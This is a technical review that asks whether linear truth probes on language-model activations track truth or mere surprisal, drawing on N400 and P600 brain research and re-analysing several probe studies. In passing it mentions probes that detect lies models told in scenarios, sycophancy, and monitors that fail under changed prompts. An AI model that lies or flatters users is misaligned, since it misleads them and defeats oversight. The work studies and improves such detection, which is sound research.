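Here N400ᵢⱼ is the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after reader i sees word j. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow for readers and words whose responses are unusually large or small for other reasons. Because the N400 is a negative voltage, a negative β₁ means that words with higher surprisal produce larger N400s. A significant β₁ shows that surprisal explains some of the variation, but other properties that correlate with surprisal could still be responsible.

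*Word surprisal predicts N400 amplitude during reading* (Frank, Otten and colleagues, 2013) applied this approach to every word of 205 sentences, with surprisal from three types of language model. *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words* (Frank, Otten and colleagues, 2015) gave a fuller account. Michaelov and Bergen report that the 2015 study found a significant correlation between surprisal and the N400. They also report that surprisal did better than measures based on the model's whole range of predictions, such as entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word.

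*So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) found that surprisal also predicted the N400 better than cloze probability, which is based on human judgements of predictability. An earlier comparison had the same outcome, but the paper explains that it was unfair to cloze. The experimenters had matched two conditions on cloze probability, leaving it little to explain, and the comparison used raw cloze probability although surprisal is a logarithm.

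In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) addressed a long-running dispute over whether the N400 reflects how predictable a word is, how similar its meaning is to the preceding context, or both. Using GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, they concluded that surprisal explains several N400 effects that researchers had attributed to different causes.

A good overall correlation can hide systematic errors, so Michaelov and Bergen checked individual comparisons. They used two recurrent neural networks (an older design than current language models) to compute surprisal for the sentences from eleven published experiments, then checked whether surprisal differed wherever the N400 did. The table gives the main results.

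| Comparison | N400 in readers | Surprisal in the networks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs" against "Prosecutors accuse defendants" | Larger for "sheriffs" | Higher for "sheriffs" | Yes |
| "Defendants" after "few prosecutors" against "most prosecutors" | Larger after "few" | No significant difference | No |
| Unlikely endings unrelated to the likeliest word, against related ones (such as "chew" for "eat") | Larger for unrelated endings | Higher for unrelated endings in one network only | Partial |
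| Borrowing a "book", "page", "hook" or "sofa" from a library | Smallest for "book", then "page"; "hook" and "sofa" alike | Same order | Yes |
| "The boat sailed down the river and coughed" against "sank" | Larger for "coughed" | Higher for "coughed" | Yes |
| "The aunt heard that he had won" against "she had won" | No significant difference | Higher for "he" | No |
| "Entrusted the recipe carrots" against "entrusted the recipe to carrots" | No significant difference | Higher without "to" | No |
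| "The murder had been witnessing" against "had been witnessed" | No significant difference | Higher for "witnessing" | No |
| "The cough syrup was witnessing" against "The murder had been witnessing" | Larger for the syrup sentence | Higher for the syrup sentence | Yes |

Surprisal predicted the N400 best for differences in how typical or sensible a word was. In three of the failures, a word clashed with the grammar or with an earlier noun, and surprisal rose but the N400 did not. One would expect this if the brain responds to such errors mostly after the N400.

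The failure with "few" is more relevant to truth because "few", like "not", can make a statement false while its main words still fit together well. Readers' N400s were somewhat sensitive to "few" but the networks' surprisal was not, which is the reverse of the grammar failures. Both networks date from before 2019, and a current model might well pass this test. The grammar failures are less likely to disappear with better models, because a model that predicts text well should give ungrammatical words a low probability.

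### Dividing surprisal into two parts

Li and Futrell try to explain both brain responses by dividing surprisal between them. Their idea is that readers first settle on something the writer probably meant, and only then deal with the difference between that and the words on the page. In *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing*, Li and Futrell (2022) write the surprisal of the word at position t as

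S_t = ⟨−ln p(W_t | W_<t)⟩ + ⟨ln [p(W_t | W_<t) / p(x_t | x_<t)]⟩

where x_t is the printed word and W_t is the word the reader takes the writer to have meant. The symbols with "<t" stand for the words before it. The angle brackets denote an average over the candidates for W_t, weighted by how likely each is given what is printed. The first term is the heuristic surprise, which Li and Futrell match to the N400, and the second is the discrepancy signal, which they match to the P600.

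In the experiment they modelled, the sentence "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing ..." ended in "anecdote", "hearse", "anecdotes" or "antidote". If "anecdote" had a probability of 0.25 here and each of the other words had a probability of 0.0002, the surprisal of "anecdote" would be 1.4 and that of each of the others would be 8.5.

A reader who sees "antidote" may well think that the writer meant "anecdote". If the reader gives that interpretation a weight of 0.8 and the literal one 0.2, the heuristic surprise is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 8.5, or about 2.8. The discrepancy signal is 0.8 × ln(0.25/0.0002) + 0.2 × ln(1), or about 5.7, and the two add up to 8.5. For "hearse", no similar word fits, so the reader keeps the literal interpretation and all of the surprisal is heuristic surprise. For "anecdotes", the reader can be almost sure that the writer meant the singular, so the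 heuristic surprise is 1.4 and the remaining 7.1 is discrepancy.

Bayes' rule gives a candidate more weight the more likely it is in the sentence and the fewer letters separate it from the printed word. "Anecdote" is one letter away from "anecdotes", two from "antidote" and six from "hearse". The next table compares the example with the averages for all sentences of each kind, which Li and Futrell computed in 2024 with a revised version of the model.

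| Last word | Worked example (heuristic + discrepancy) | Computed averages for this kind of word | GPT-2 surprisal | Response in readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | 1.4 + 0 | 0.53 + 0.08 | 5.20 | Baseline |
| hearse | 8.5 + 0 | 4.74 + 0.21 | 8.74 | N400 |
| anecdotes | 1.4 + 7.1 | 1.05 + 1.79 | 7.53 | P600 |
| antidote | 2.8 + 5.7 | 2.63 + 1.39 | 8.49 | Smaller N400 and smaller P600 |

The equation is true by definition, since the terms containing W_t cancel when one adds the two parts. The claim that the brain's two responses divide at the same point is empirical and could be false. In the 2022 analysis, dividing surprisal mainly helped to predict the P600. The discrepancy signal predicted the P600 (t = 3.64), whereas undivided surprisal did not (t = 0.20). Heuristic surprise predicted the N400 (t = −6.57) only slightly better than undivided surprisal did (t = −5.76).

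The 2024 version renames the parts shallow and deep surprisal, and counts similarity of meaning as well as spelling. It also describes how thoroughly the reader takes in the printed word. If p₀(w) is the probability of word w before the reader sees anything and d(w, x) is its distance from the printed word x, the reader's beliefs become

p_λ(w) ∝ p₀(w) · exp[−λ d(w, x)]

When λ = 0, the reader ignores the printed word and keeps the original expectations. As λ grows, the reader's beliefs settle on the printed word. Shallow surprisal is the change from p₀ to p_λ at a moderate λ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Deep surprisal is the rest of the total surprisal.

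Li and Futrell tested this version on individual trials from three experiments. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three. Deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two (t = 2.14 and 2.79) but not in the third (t = 1.55), while undivided surprisal did not predict it in any. In the third experiment, the experimenters had swapped nouns between clauses, for example changing which person evicted which. These swaps hardly changed GPT-2's surprisal, so there was almost no difference to divide into shallow and deep parts.

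The results for the other experiments deserve less confidence because Li and Futrell chose λ for each experiment by looking at which value gave a sensible pattern. The values range from 0.6 to 2. For the Brothers sentences, they used 1.5 without a story and 0.8 with one. This change in λ helped produce the P600 with a story, so the model did not predict that a story would bring one out.

Li and Futrell also obtained the candidate words by showing GPT-3 four example corrections and then asking it to correct each sentence. One example, "The hearty meal was devouring", corrected to "devoured", came from an experiment their model was supposed to explain, though they report similar results with other ways of generating candidates. Their model also has no separate quantity for the frontal positivity, although Brothers and colleagues found that this wave differs clearly from the P600.

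A further prediction is that, for a given surprisal, trials with a larger N400 will have a smaller P600. All three experiments show this pattern, but slow drifts in voltage could also produce it. If the voltage drifts upwards during a trial, the N400, a negative wave, looks smaller and the later P600, a positive wave, looks larger. Li and Futrell argue that this kind of overlap does not explain everything, because both responses increase with surprisal.

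### Rival explanations of the N400 and P600

The Sentence Gestalt model, a neural network that learns to predict what a sentence means, explains the N400 as a change in predicted meaning. Li and Futrell give its formula as

N400 ∝ Σₖ |φₖ(after the word) − φₖ(before the word)|

where each φₖ is one of the numbers with which the network represents the meaning of the sentence so far. Suppose three of these numbers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 before a word and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 after it. The changes are 0.8, 0.7 and 0, so the predicted N400 is proportional to 1.5.

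This update can differ from surprisal. After "She lay down on the", a rare synonym for "sofa" would have high surprisal but would barely change the expected meaning for a reader who knows the word. Li and Futrell show that their shallow surprisal takes almost the same form as this update if one replaces words with numerical representations of meaning, so the two accounts may be more similar than they seem.

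According to the retrieval-integration account, the N400 reflects how hard it is to retrieve a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects how hard it is to fit that meaning into the interpretation of the whole sentence. This explains the responses to "The hearty meal was devouring" without assuming that readers mentally correct the verb. "Meal" makes "devouring" easy to retrieve, so the N400 is small, but it is hard to make sense of a meal that devours, so the P600 is large.

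Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues (2021) implemented this account as a neural network in *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension*. The network estimates the N400, the P600 and a "comprehension-centric" surprisal, which depends on how the network interprets the sentence as well as on the string of words. They linked this surprisal to reading times and to the P600, whereas surprisal is usually linked to the N400. Both links can be right, because comprehension-centric surprisal measures something different from the usual kind.

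The account has problems too. Li and Futrell cite Ettinger's finding that an earlier version of the network stopped reproducing the human pattern after a change in how often its training sentences showed particular people doing particular things to each other. They also tested a proposal that ties the P600 to the size of the correction a network makes when it learns from a prediction error, and it fitted the data less well than their own model.

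These accounts differ on what each wave means, but none derives both waves from the probability of the printed word alone. Each also needs the words that might have been intended, a representation of the sentence's meaning, or a model of the situation. Surprisal measures only how improbable a word was, not why it was improbable. Even for the N400, Li and Futrell note evidence from Michaelov and Bergen's later work that it may grow more slowly than surprisal.

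### Equal surprisal with different kinds of misfit

The sentences about the chef show that two conditions can be closely matched on surprisal and still produce different brain responses. Over all the sentences of this kind, GPT-2's average surprisal was 13.52 for the grammatical error and 13.41 for the semantic one. Michaelov and Bergen's two networks did not distinguish the two errors significantly either (p = 0.274 and 0.056). Yet the missing "to" produced a P600 in readers and "carrots" did not.

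In Li and Futrell's model, the grammatical error is mostly deep (3.81 deep, 1.97 shallow) and the semantic error is almost entirely shallow (0.17 deep, 7.99 shallow). Each pair adds up to much less than 13 because the researchers recalculated the probabilities within a small set of candidate words. This makes the individual values rough, but the contrast between the pairs is large enough to hold anyway.

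An anomalous sentence can also have the same surprisal as a normal one. "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served" reverses the usual roles, and sentences like it produced a P600 in readers. Yet GPT-2's average surprisal at the verb was 5.49 for the reversed sentences and 5.50 for the normal ones. A stronger model's surprisal would probably reflect the reversal, which is another reason to measure surprisal with the model under study.

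A truth probe could exploit such differences in the same way. Suppose that a probe's falsehood score for a statement is

score = a·S + b·M + c·G + d·F

where S is surprisal, M is 1 if the main words fit together badly in meaning, G is 1 if there is a grammatical error and F is 1 if the statement is false. If a researcher compares false statements with true ones of equal surprisal, the first term cancels. The remaining difference is

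b·(difference in M) + c·(difference in G) + d

so the probe can still separate the two groups when d is zero.

For example, the researcher might compare "Dutch trains are white" with "Dutch trains is yellow" and find that "white" in the first has the same surprisal as "is" in the second. The first sentence is false and its words fit badly, while the second is true but ungrammatical. A probe that responded only to M would separate many such pairs perfectly, and surprisal could not explain its success. But like a detector based on the N400, it would misclassify "Dutch trains are not white" as false.

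Regressing the scores on surprisal does not solve the problem, because it removes the part of the score that rises or falls with surprisal but leaves any part that depends on the kind of misfit. An ordinary linear regression would also miss a response like the frontal positivity, which rises and then falls as surprisal increases.

None of this shows that language models sort misfits as brains do. But a model's activations contain thousands of numbers, and training doesn't require the model to represent every kind of misfit along a single direction. A probe trained on one kind of false statement may therefore find a direction specific to that kind of misfit. Comparing true and false statements matched for surprisal will reveal this only if the true statements contain the same misfit, as "Dutch trains are not white" does.

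## Probable and true statements in the Geometry of Truth experiments

"Dutch trains are not white" is true, although "white" fits badly with "trains". Some of the first truth probes got many statements like this wrong. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the networks did fairly well even on topics outside their training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on statements containing "not".

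The rebuilt probes classified 81 to 83% of ordinary scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. Their accuracy on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing, since about half of those statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose but was still poor, at 53 to 60%.

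The word "not" evidently reversed the relation between truth and whatever the probes found, as it reverses the relation between truth and the N400 in human readers. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes learned some property that correlated with truth in the training data. They did not measure how probable the statements were, so their results cannot show whether the property was surprise. They list other candidates, including being commonly believed and written in the style of Wikipedia. Better training data can exclude some of these but probably not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and most such statements are also widely believed.

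Training without labels did not help. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, gives a probe pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the second pushes them apart. At LLaMA's last layer, the average score was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones. A pair with these scores has a loss of only 0.001, even though the probe had merely learned to detect "not" and was 55% accurate.

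### The "likely" dataset

Marks and Tegmark's study, published later in 2023 and revised in 2024, was the first to test directly whether truth probes respond to probability. It used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a historical record of what one early family of models represented.

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements from templates and measured how strongly their truth correlated with the log probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B gave them.

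| Statements | Example | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |

A probe that responds only to probability should therefore do well on the affirmative sets and worse than chance on the negated ones. To get such a probe, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", which contains 10,000 texts with no factual claim to judge. They used the original LLaMA-13B to generate up to 100 tokens of free text, and for the last token they took either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. A blurb for a market report on sweaters ends with the likeliest token, "for", in "the latent demand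 outlook for". A programmer's question ends with an unlikely token, "together", in "I have installed python 3.7 together".

Probes trained to separate probable from improbable endings were accurate on the Spanish translations. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, as expected of a surprise detector.

Truth probes behaved differently. Marks and Tegmark trained some on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and on the corresponding statements with "smaller". For the two larger models, these probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three training methods. This is impressive because the two kinds of statement have little in common, but a detector of surprise would also do well on the translations, so the result does not rule out surprise.

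The negated translations are a much better test, because truth and log probability correlate at −0.89 in that dataset. Adding negated statements about cities to a training set of affirmative ones improved accuracy mainly on these translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which re-examines several published probes, reports that the resulting probes were 96 to 99% accurate on them, which no detector of surprise could achieve.

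### How a mixed probe can reverse

Suppose that a model represents both truth and expectedness, and that a statement's activation is

x = a·t·u + b·e·v

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and e is +1 for an expected statement and −1 for an unexpected one. The vectors u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, and a and b are the strengths of the two signals. Let half of the statements be true and half expected, and let r be the correlation between t and e in the training data. The average of e is then r for true statements and −r for false ones, so the difference-in-means direction is

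θ = 2a·u + 2rb·v

and the score of a new statement is

θ·x = 2a²·t + 2rb²·e

If t and e have a correlation of r′ in the test data, the average score of true statements minus that of false ones is

4a² + 4rr′b²

The first term comes from truth and always helps the probe. The second comes from expectedness and hurts the probe whenever r and r′ have opposite signs. For a probe trained on cities and tested on negated cities, r is 0.85 and r′ is −0.63. With a = 1 and b = 1, the difference is +1.86. With a = 1 and b = 2, it is −4.57, so the probe gives false statements higher scores on average. This calculation is only an illustration, because real log probabilities are not simply high or low.

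This second probe would still do well in an ordinary test. Its scores are 2t + 6.8e, so it classifies a statement correctly exactly when t and e agree, which they do for (1 + 0.85)/2, or 92.5%, of the affirmative statements and (1 − 0.63)/2, or 18.5%, of the negated ones. A researcher who saw only the negated result might conclude that the model does not represent truth, even though a is 1 and the model does contain a truth signal.

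Adding negated statements to the training data helps because it brings r close to zero. If half of the training set has a correlation of 0.85 and the other half −0.63, the overall correlation is 0.11. On negated translations, b would then have to be more than 3.2 times a for the average difference to reverse. For a probe trained on affirmative cities alone, b would only have to be 1.15 times a.

Without a truth signal, *a* would be zero and the difference on negated translations would be negative, at 4 × 0.11 × (−0.89)·*b*². Under this simple model, accuracies of 96 to 99% therefore require some truth signal in the activations. A real language model may also represent other properties that correlate with truth in both sets of statements.

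### Changing the model's answers

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations and checked whether the model's answers changed.

The Geometry of Truth first looked for the activations that affect whether the model calls a statement true or false. The experimenters gave the model two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the activations, and copied them into the Chicago run one at a time. Copying moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the statement seemed most likely to represent its truth, so the later experiments changed those.

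In these experiments the model judged Spanish translations, again after two labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the result with a normalized indirect effect. For false statements it is

(D\* − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and D\* is its value for false statements after the change. Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and that adding the direction raises the figure for false statements to +0.18. The effect is then 0.98/1.4, or 0.70. At 0 the change does nothing, and at 1 the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths.

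The table gives the effects for difference-in-means directions.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

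The last row is evidence against taking such effects as proof that a direction represents truth. The "likely" direction comes from text with no true or false statements, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. These effects were weaker than those of the best truth direction but stronger than those of the direction from both kinds of number comparison, whose probe classified over 95% of the same translations correctly. In the 70B model, the "likely" direction made the model treat false statements as true about as well as most truth directions did, but was much worse at making it treat true statements as false.

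Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the translations may have caused the result, though they also list it among the questions they could not answer. The prompt is another reason I find their suggestion plausible.

The prompt's examples label "'fruta' means 'goat'" as false and "'carne' means 'meat'" as true. These labels fit both the rule "answer TRUE if the statement is true" and the simpler rule "answer TRUE if the words go together". A model that relied partly on the simpler rule would change its answer when a researcher made a statement look more expected.

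The size of the change may matter too. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false training statement the score of the average true one. If δ is the difference between the two class means and w is the probe's direction, the added vector is

(w·δ / |w|²)·w

The length of the added vector is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. A difference-in-means probe points along δ and so adds all of it, whereas a logistic regression probe at 80 degrees to δ adds a vector only 17% as long. This could explain part of the gap between the two methods' effects. In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction from "likely" had effects of just 0.05 and 0.08. Comparing each direction with random vectors of the same length would show how much of its effect is due to length.

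Later work also makes it less surprising that an imperfect direction can change a model's answers. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found sets of directions in several model families that reliably flip a model's answers to factual statements. Changing the answers therefore doesn't show that a particular direction is the model's representation of truth.

Marks and Tegmark measured these effects only on affirmative translations, so repeating the experiment on negated ones would be more informative. Adding a truth direction to "'nariz' does not mean 'nose'" should move the answer towards "TRUE", whereas adding a direction that represents how well the words go together should, if anything, move it towards "FALSE".

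### A separate direction for polarity

Marks and Tegmark also noticed that the effect of "not" varies by layer. In the early layers of the 13B model, city statements and their negations separated into true and false along opposite directions. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they aligned. They suggest that early layers represent something like "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China", and that later layers represent something closer to truth.

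Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into an explanation of why probes fail on negated statements. They describe two directions, a general truth direction g and a polarity-sensitive one q. With polarity p equal to +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, the relevant part of the activation is

x = t·g + t·p·q

For affirmative statements, the true ones differ from the false ones by 2(g + q), and for negated statements they differ by 2(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements gives an average difference on negated ones of

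4(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe reverses if q is longer than g. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q.

In the city data, the product t·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements with "Japan". The polarity-sensitive direction therefore marks whether the city is actually in the country. In these data, it could equally well mark whether the country is expected, because "France" is the likelier ending with or without "not".

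The probe that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea accounts for both truth and polarity. As described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a linear regression finds a direction that predicts truth, and a logistic regression finds one that separates affirmative from negated statements. A final classifier then combines each statement's positions along these two directions. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, the probe classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. It also detected lies that models told in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In a discussion of the work, its author acknowledged that the general direction might itself be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every kind of statement.

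*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of newer models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false almost perfectly on other such statements. But between layers 4 and 10, it ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

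The two directions explain this well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction pattern as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth. In practice, a truth probe's near-perfect accuracy on affirmative statements is almost no evidence that its layer is a good choice.

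*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) suggests why a model trained only to predict text might develop a truth signal separate from expectedness. Small networks first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved their predictions. The separation presumably helps because a text that already contains a false statement is more likely to contain another. Such a signal would differ from a word's surprisal, which depends on the preceding text, by helping to predict later text.

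### Baselines that see only the wording

A truth probe may succeed because certain words occur more often in true statements. Garg tested this by training classifiers on the text alone, using counts of short sequences of letters and words. These classifiers did little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but they reached 97 to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, where the words largely reveal the answer. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on number comparisons therefore shows very little about the model.

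Testing on a different kind of statement is more informative. A text classifier trained on number comparisons was correct for 49% of the Spanish translations, while the published truth probes reached 97%. Garg expresses the advantage as a share of the possible improvement:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

For training on cities and negated cities and testing on negated translations, the text classifier reached 50% and the truth probes 96 to 99%.

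These comparisons rule out simple word cues but not surprise. A classifier trained only on number words has no information about whether "goat" is a likely translation of "fruta", but the language model does. The experiments lack a baseline classifier that uses each statement's surprisal under the model being studied. Such a classifier would do very well on the affirmative translations, so a truth probe's 97% there would no longer look remarkable. It would do badly on the negated translations unless someone reversed its sign, so the truth probes' success on those is better evidence that they detect more than surprise.

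*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) also compared linear probes with models' own answers. It asked two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, whether statements were true, and compared the probabilities of their answers with the probes' output. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the answer was uncertain. On a set of science questions, a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time, against 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the answers, so each contained some information that the other lacked. However, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets.

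### Harder tasks and different instructions

Checking that Paris is in France requires only one fact. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on simple city statements also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but failed on these counting statements. A probe trained on an easier counting task with two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82.

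Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. The false answers differed from the correct ones by at most 10, so they were not obviously wrong. These failures don't show whether the probes detect truth or surprise, because a model that cannot work out a sum has no basis for representing the wrong answer as false or for assigning it a lower probability than the right one.

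A much more useful result comes from the probe trained on one-operation sums. At layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of city statement: simple, negated and joined by "and". Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the figure for negated statements must have been above 0.85. The probe's training data contained no negated statements, and the correct answers in it were presumably the expected ones. If the probe had measured only surprise, it should have ranked false negated statements above true ones.

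Truth directions also depend on whether the prompt includes a question. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?". In the early and middle layers, the directions with and without the question were quite different, and for simple facts they were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements sometimes failed badly when the question was present. But with a question in the prompt, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to city statements, and the average AUROC for one-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0. A monitor trained on bare statements may therefore be unreliable when the prompt includes a request for a judgement. The experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Longer statements were also harder, so length may account for part of the drop in performance on difficult tasks.

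*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that truth directions range from general ones to ones that work only for a particular kind of truth. Probes trained on facts failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and vice versa. Training on all the kinds together still produced a direction that worked across them. A probe can therefore fail on a new kind of falsehood for reasons unrelated to surprise.

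### Plausible falsehoods and surprising truths

The "likely" texts cover a fairly narrow range of surprising text. They end at the critical token, often mid-sentence, whereas the factual statements end with a full stop. A probe trained on the "likely" texts may therefore learn how a model processes an odd word at that word, rather than what the model still represents about it one token later. The unlikely tokens also varied in how unlikely they were. The 100th most likely token is very improbable after "The United States of" but may be an ordinary word at the start of a new sentence. Many of the odd endings, such as "python 3.7 together", are closer to grammatical errors than to unusual claims about the world.

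A more important gap is that, in the datasets with the strong negative correlations, every statement contains "not". In the city and translation data, one can work out the truth of a statement from two things: whether its main words belong together and whether it contains "not". A model that combined these two would appear to represent truth on all four datasets. It would be wrong about "The Spanish word 'embarazada' means 'embarrassed'", where the words look as if they belong together and the statement is false. (The word means "pregnant".)

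Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries and translations in their false statements at random, so few of these statements sound plausible. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is typical. They also left out cities that share a name with another large city, which avoids ambiguity but removes some natural examples of surprising truths. Their less controlled datasets include more plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that the Malacca sultanate was officially Christian, but some of the statements in those datasets are ambiguous, and overall accuracy doesn't show how well the probes classified the plausible falsehoods.

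A fuller test would use only affirmative statements and vary truth and surprisal independently, with surprisal measured in the model under study. It would include common misconceptions and true facts that few people would guess, and check that the model can identify the right answer in each case. Marks and Tegmark say that their statements cannot distinguish truth from being commonly believed. Misconceptions would help separate the two because they are commonly believed but false.

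## True and false statements in unfamiliar wording or about unknown things

A statement can be improbable because of its wording alone. The misspelling in "The city of Paris is in Frnace" makes the statement very unlikely, but it is still true. A statement can also mention something absent from the model's training data, such as a small village or a new drug. Marks and Tegmark's "likely" texts varied the probability of the last token, but not how familiar a true or false statement was as a whole.

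### Typing errors, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made statements less familiar while trying to keep their content. They inserted, deleted or replaced one to five characters at random, or added stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. They also rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. A further version negated the statements.

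The statements came from four datasets. True-False, which Azaria and Mitchell compiled for their probes, contains simple facts about topics such as cities and animals. The other three consist of questions. OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, TruthfulQA concerns common misconceptions, and MMLU covers school and professional subjects. Haller and colleagues paired each question with one of its possible answers, right or wrong.

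They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activations at the last token. They also asked the model itself, after six worked examples, whether each statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and calculated

score = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for every altered version of the statements, over 2,000 in total. A probe trained on clean statements might fail on misspelt ones only because it had never seen any. If a probe retrained on misspelt statements also fails, the activations probably separate true from false less well. However, the researchers chose the layer for each probe using the original statements, so the separation may have survived at a different layer.

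The researchers calculated the average perplexity and AUROC for each version of a dataset, then fitted a line through the results. A steeper downward slope means the separation between true and false statements falls faster as the text becomes less familiar. Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on True-False with all three methods, and all its slopes were negative.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Asking the model |
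|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but in a regression with one predictor, a slope standardized in the usual way equals the correlation and cannot go below −1. They must have scaled the data differently, which makes the exact values hard to interpret. The signs and rough order of the slopes are more informative.

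Models also differed more than the paper's conclusion suggests. With the neural network probe, Llama 3.1 70B had a slope of −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU, while Gemma-3 4B had slopes of −0.07 and +0.29. The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3 4B was 0.00 on all four datasets. A slope of zero may mean that the separation between true and false statements is robust, but a probe that never worked would also produce one. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC started at only 0.59.

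Perplexity is an indirect measure of how familiar a text is, so the researchers checked it against the public training data of OLMo, a family of language models. They counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurred in those data, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Over 12 versions of True-False, this measure correlated with perplexity at −0.69. Separation also fell as the counts fell. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable measure of familiarity here, although the correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

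### Unfamiliar wording affects true and false statements alike

It is tempting to conclude that the probes were reading surprise, since they got worse as perplexity rose. But Haller and colleagues altered the true and false statements in the same way, so both became more surprising. Suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each class, and that d is the difference between the two averages. Then

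AUROC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

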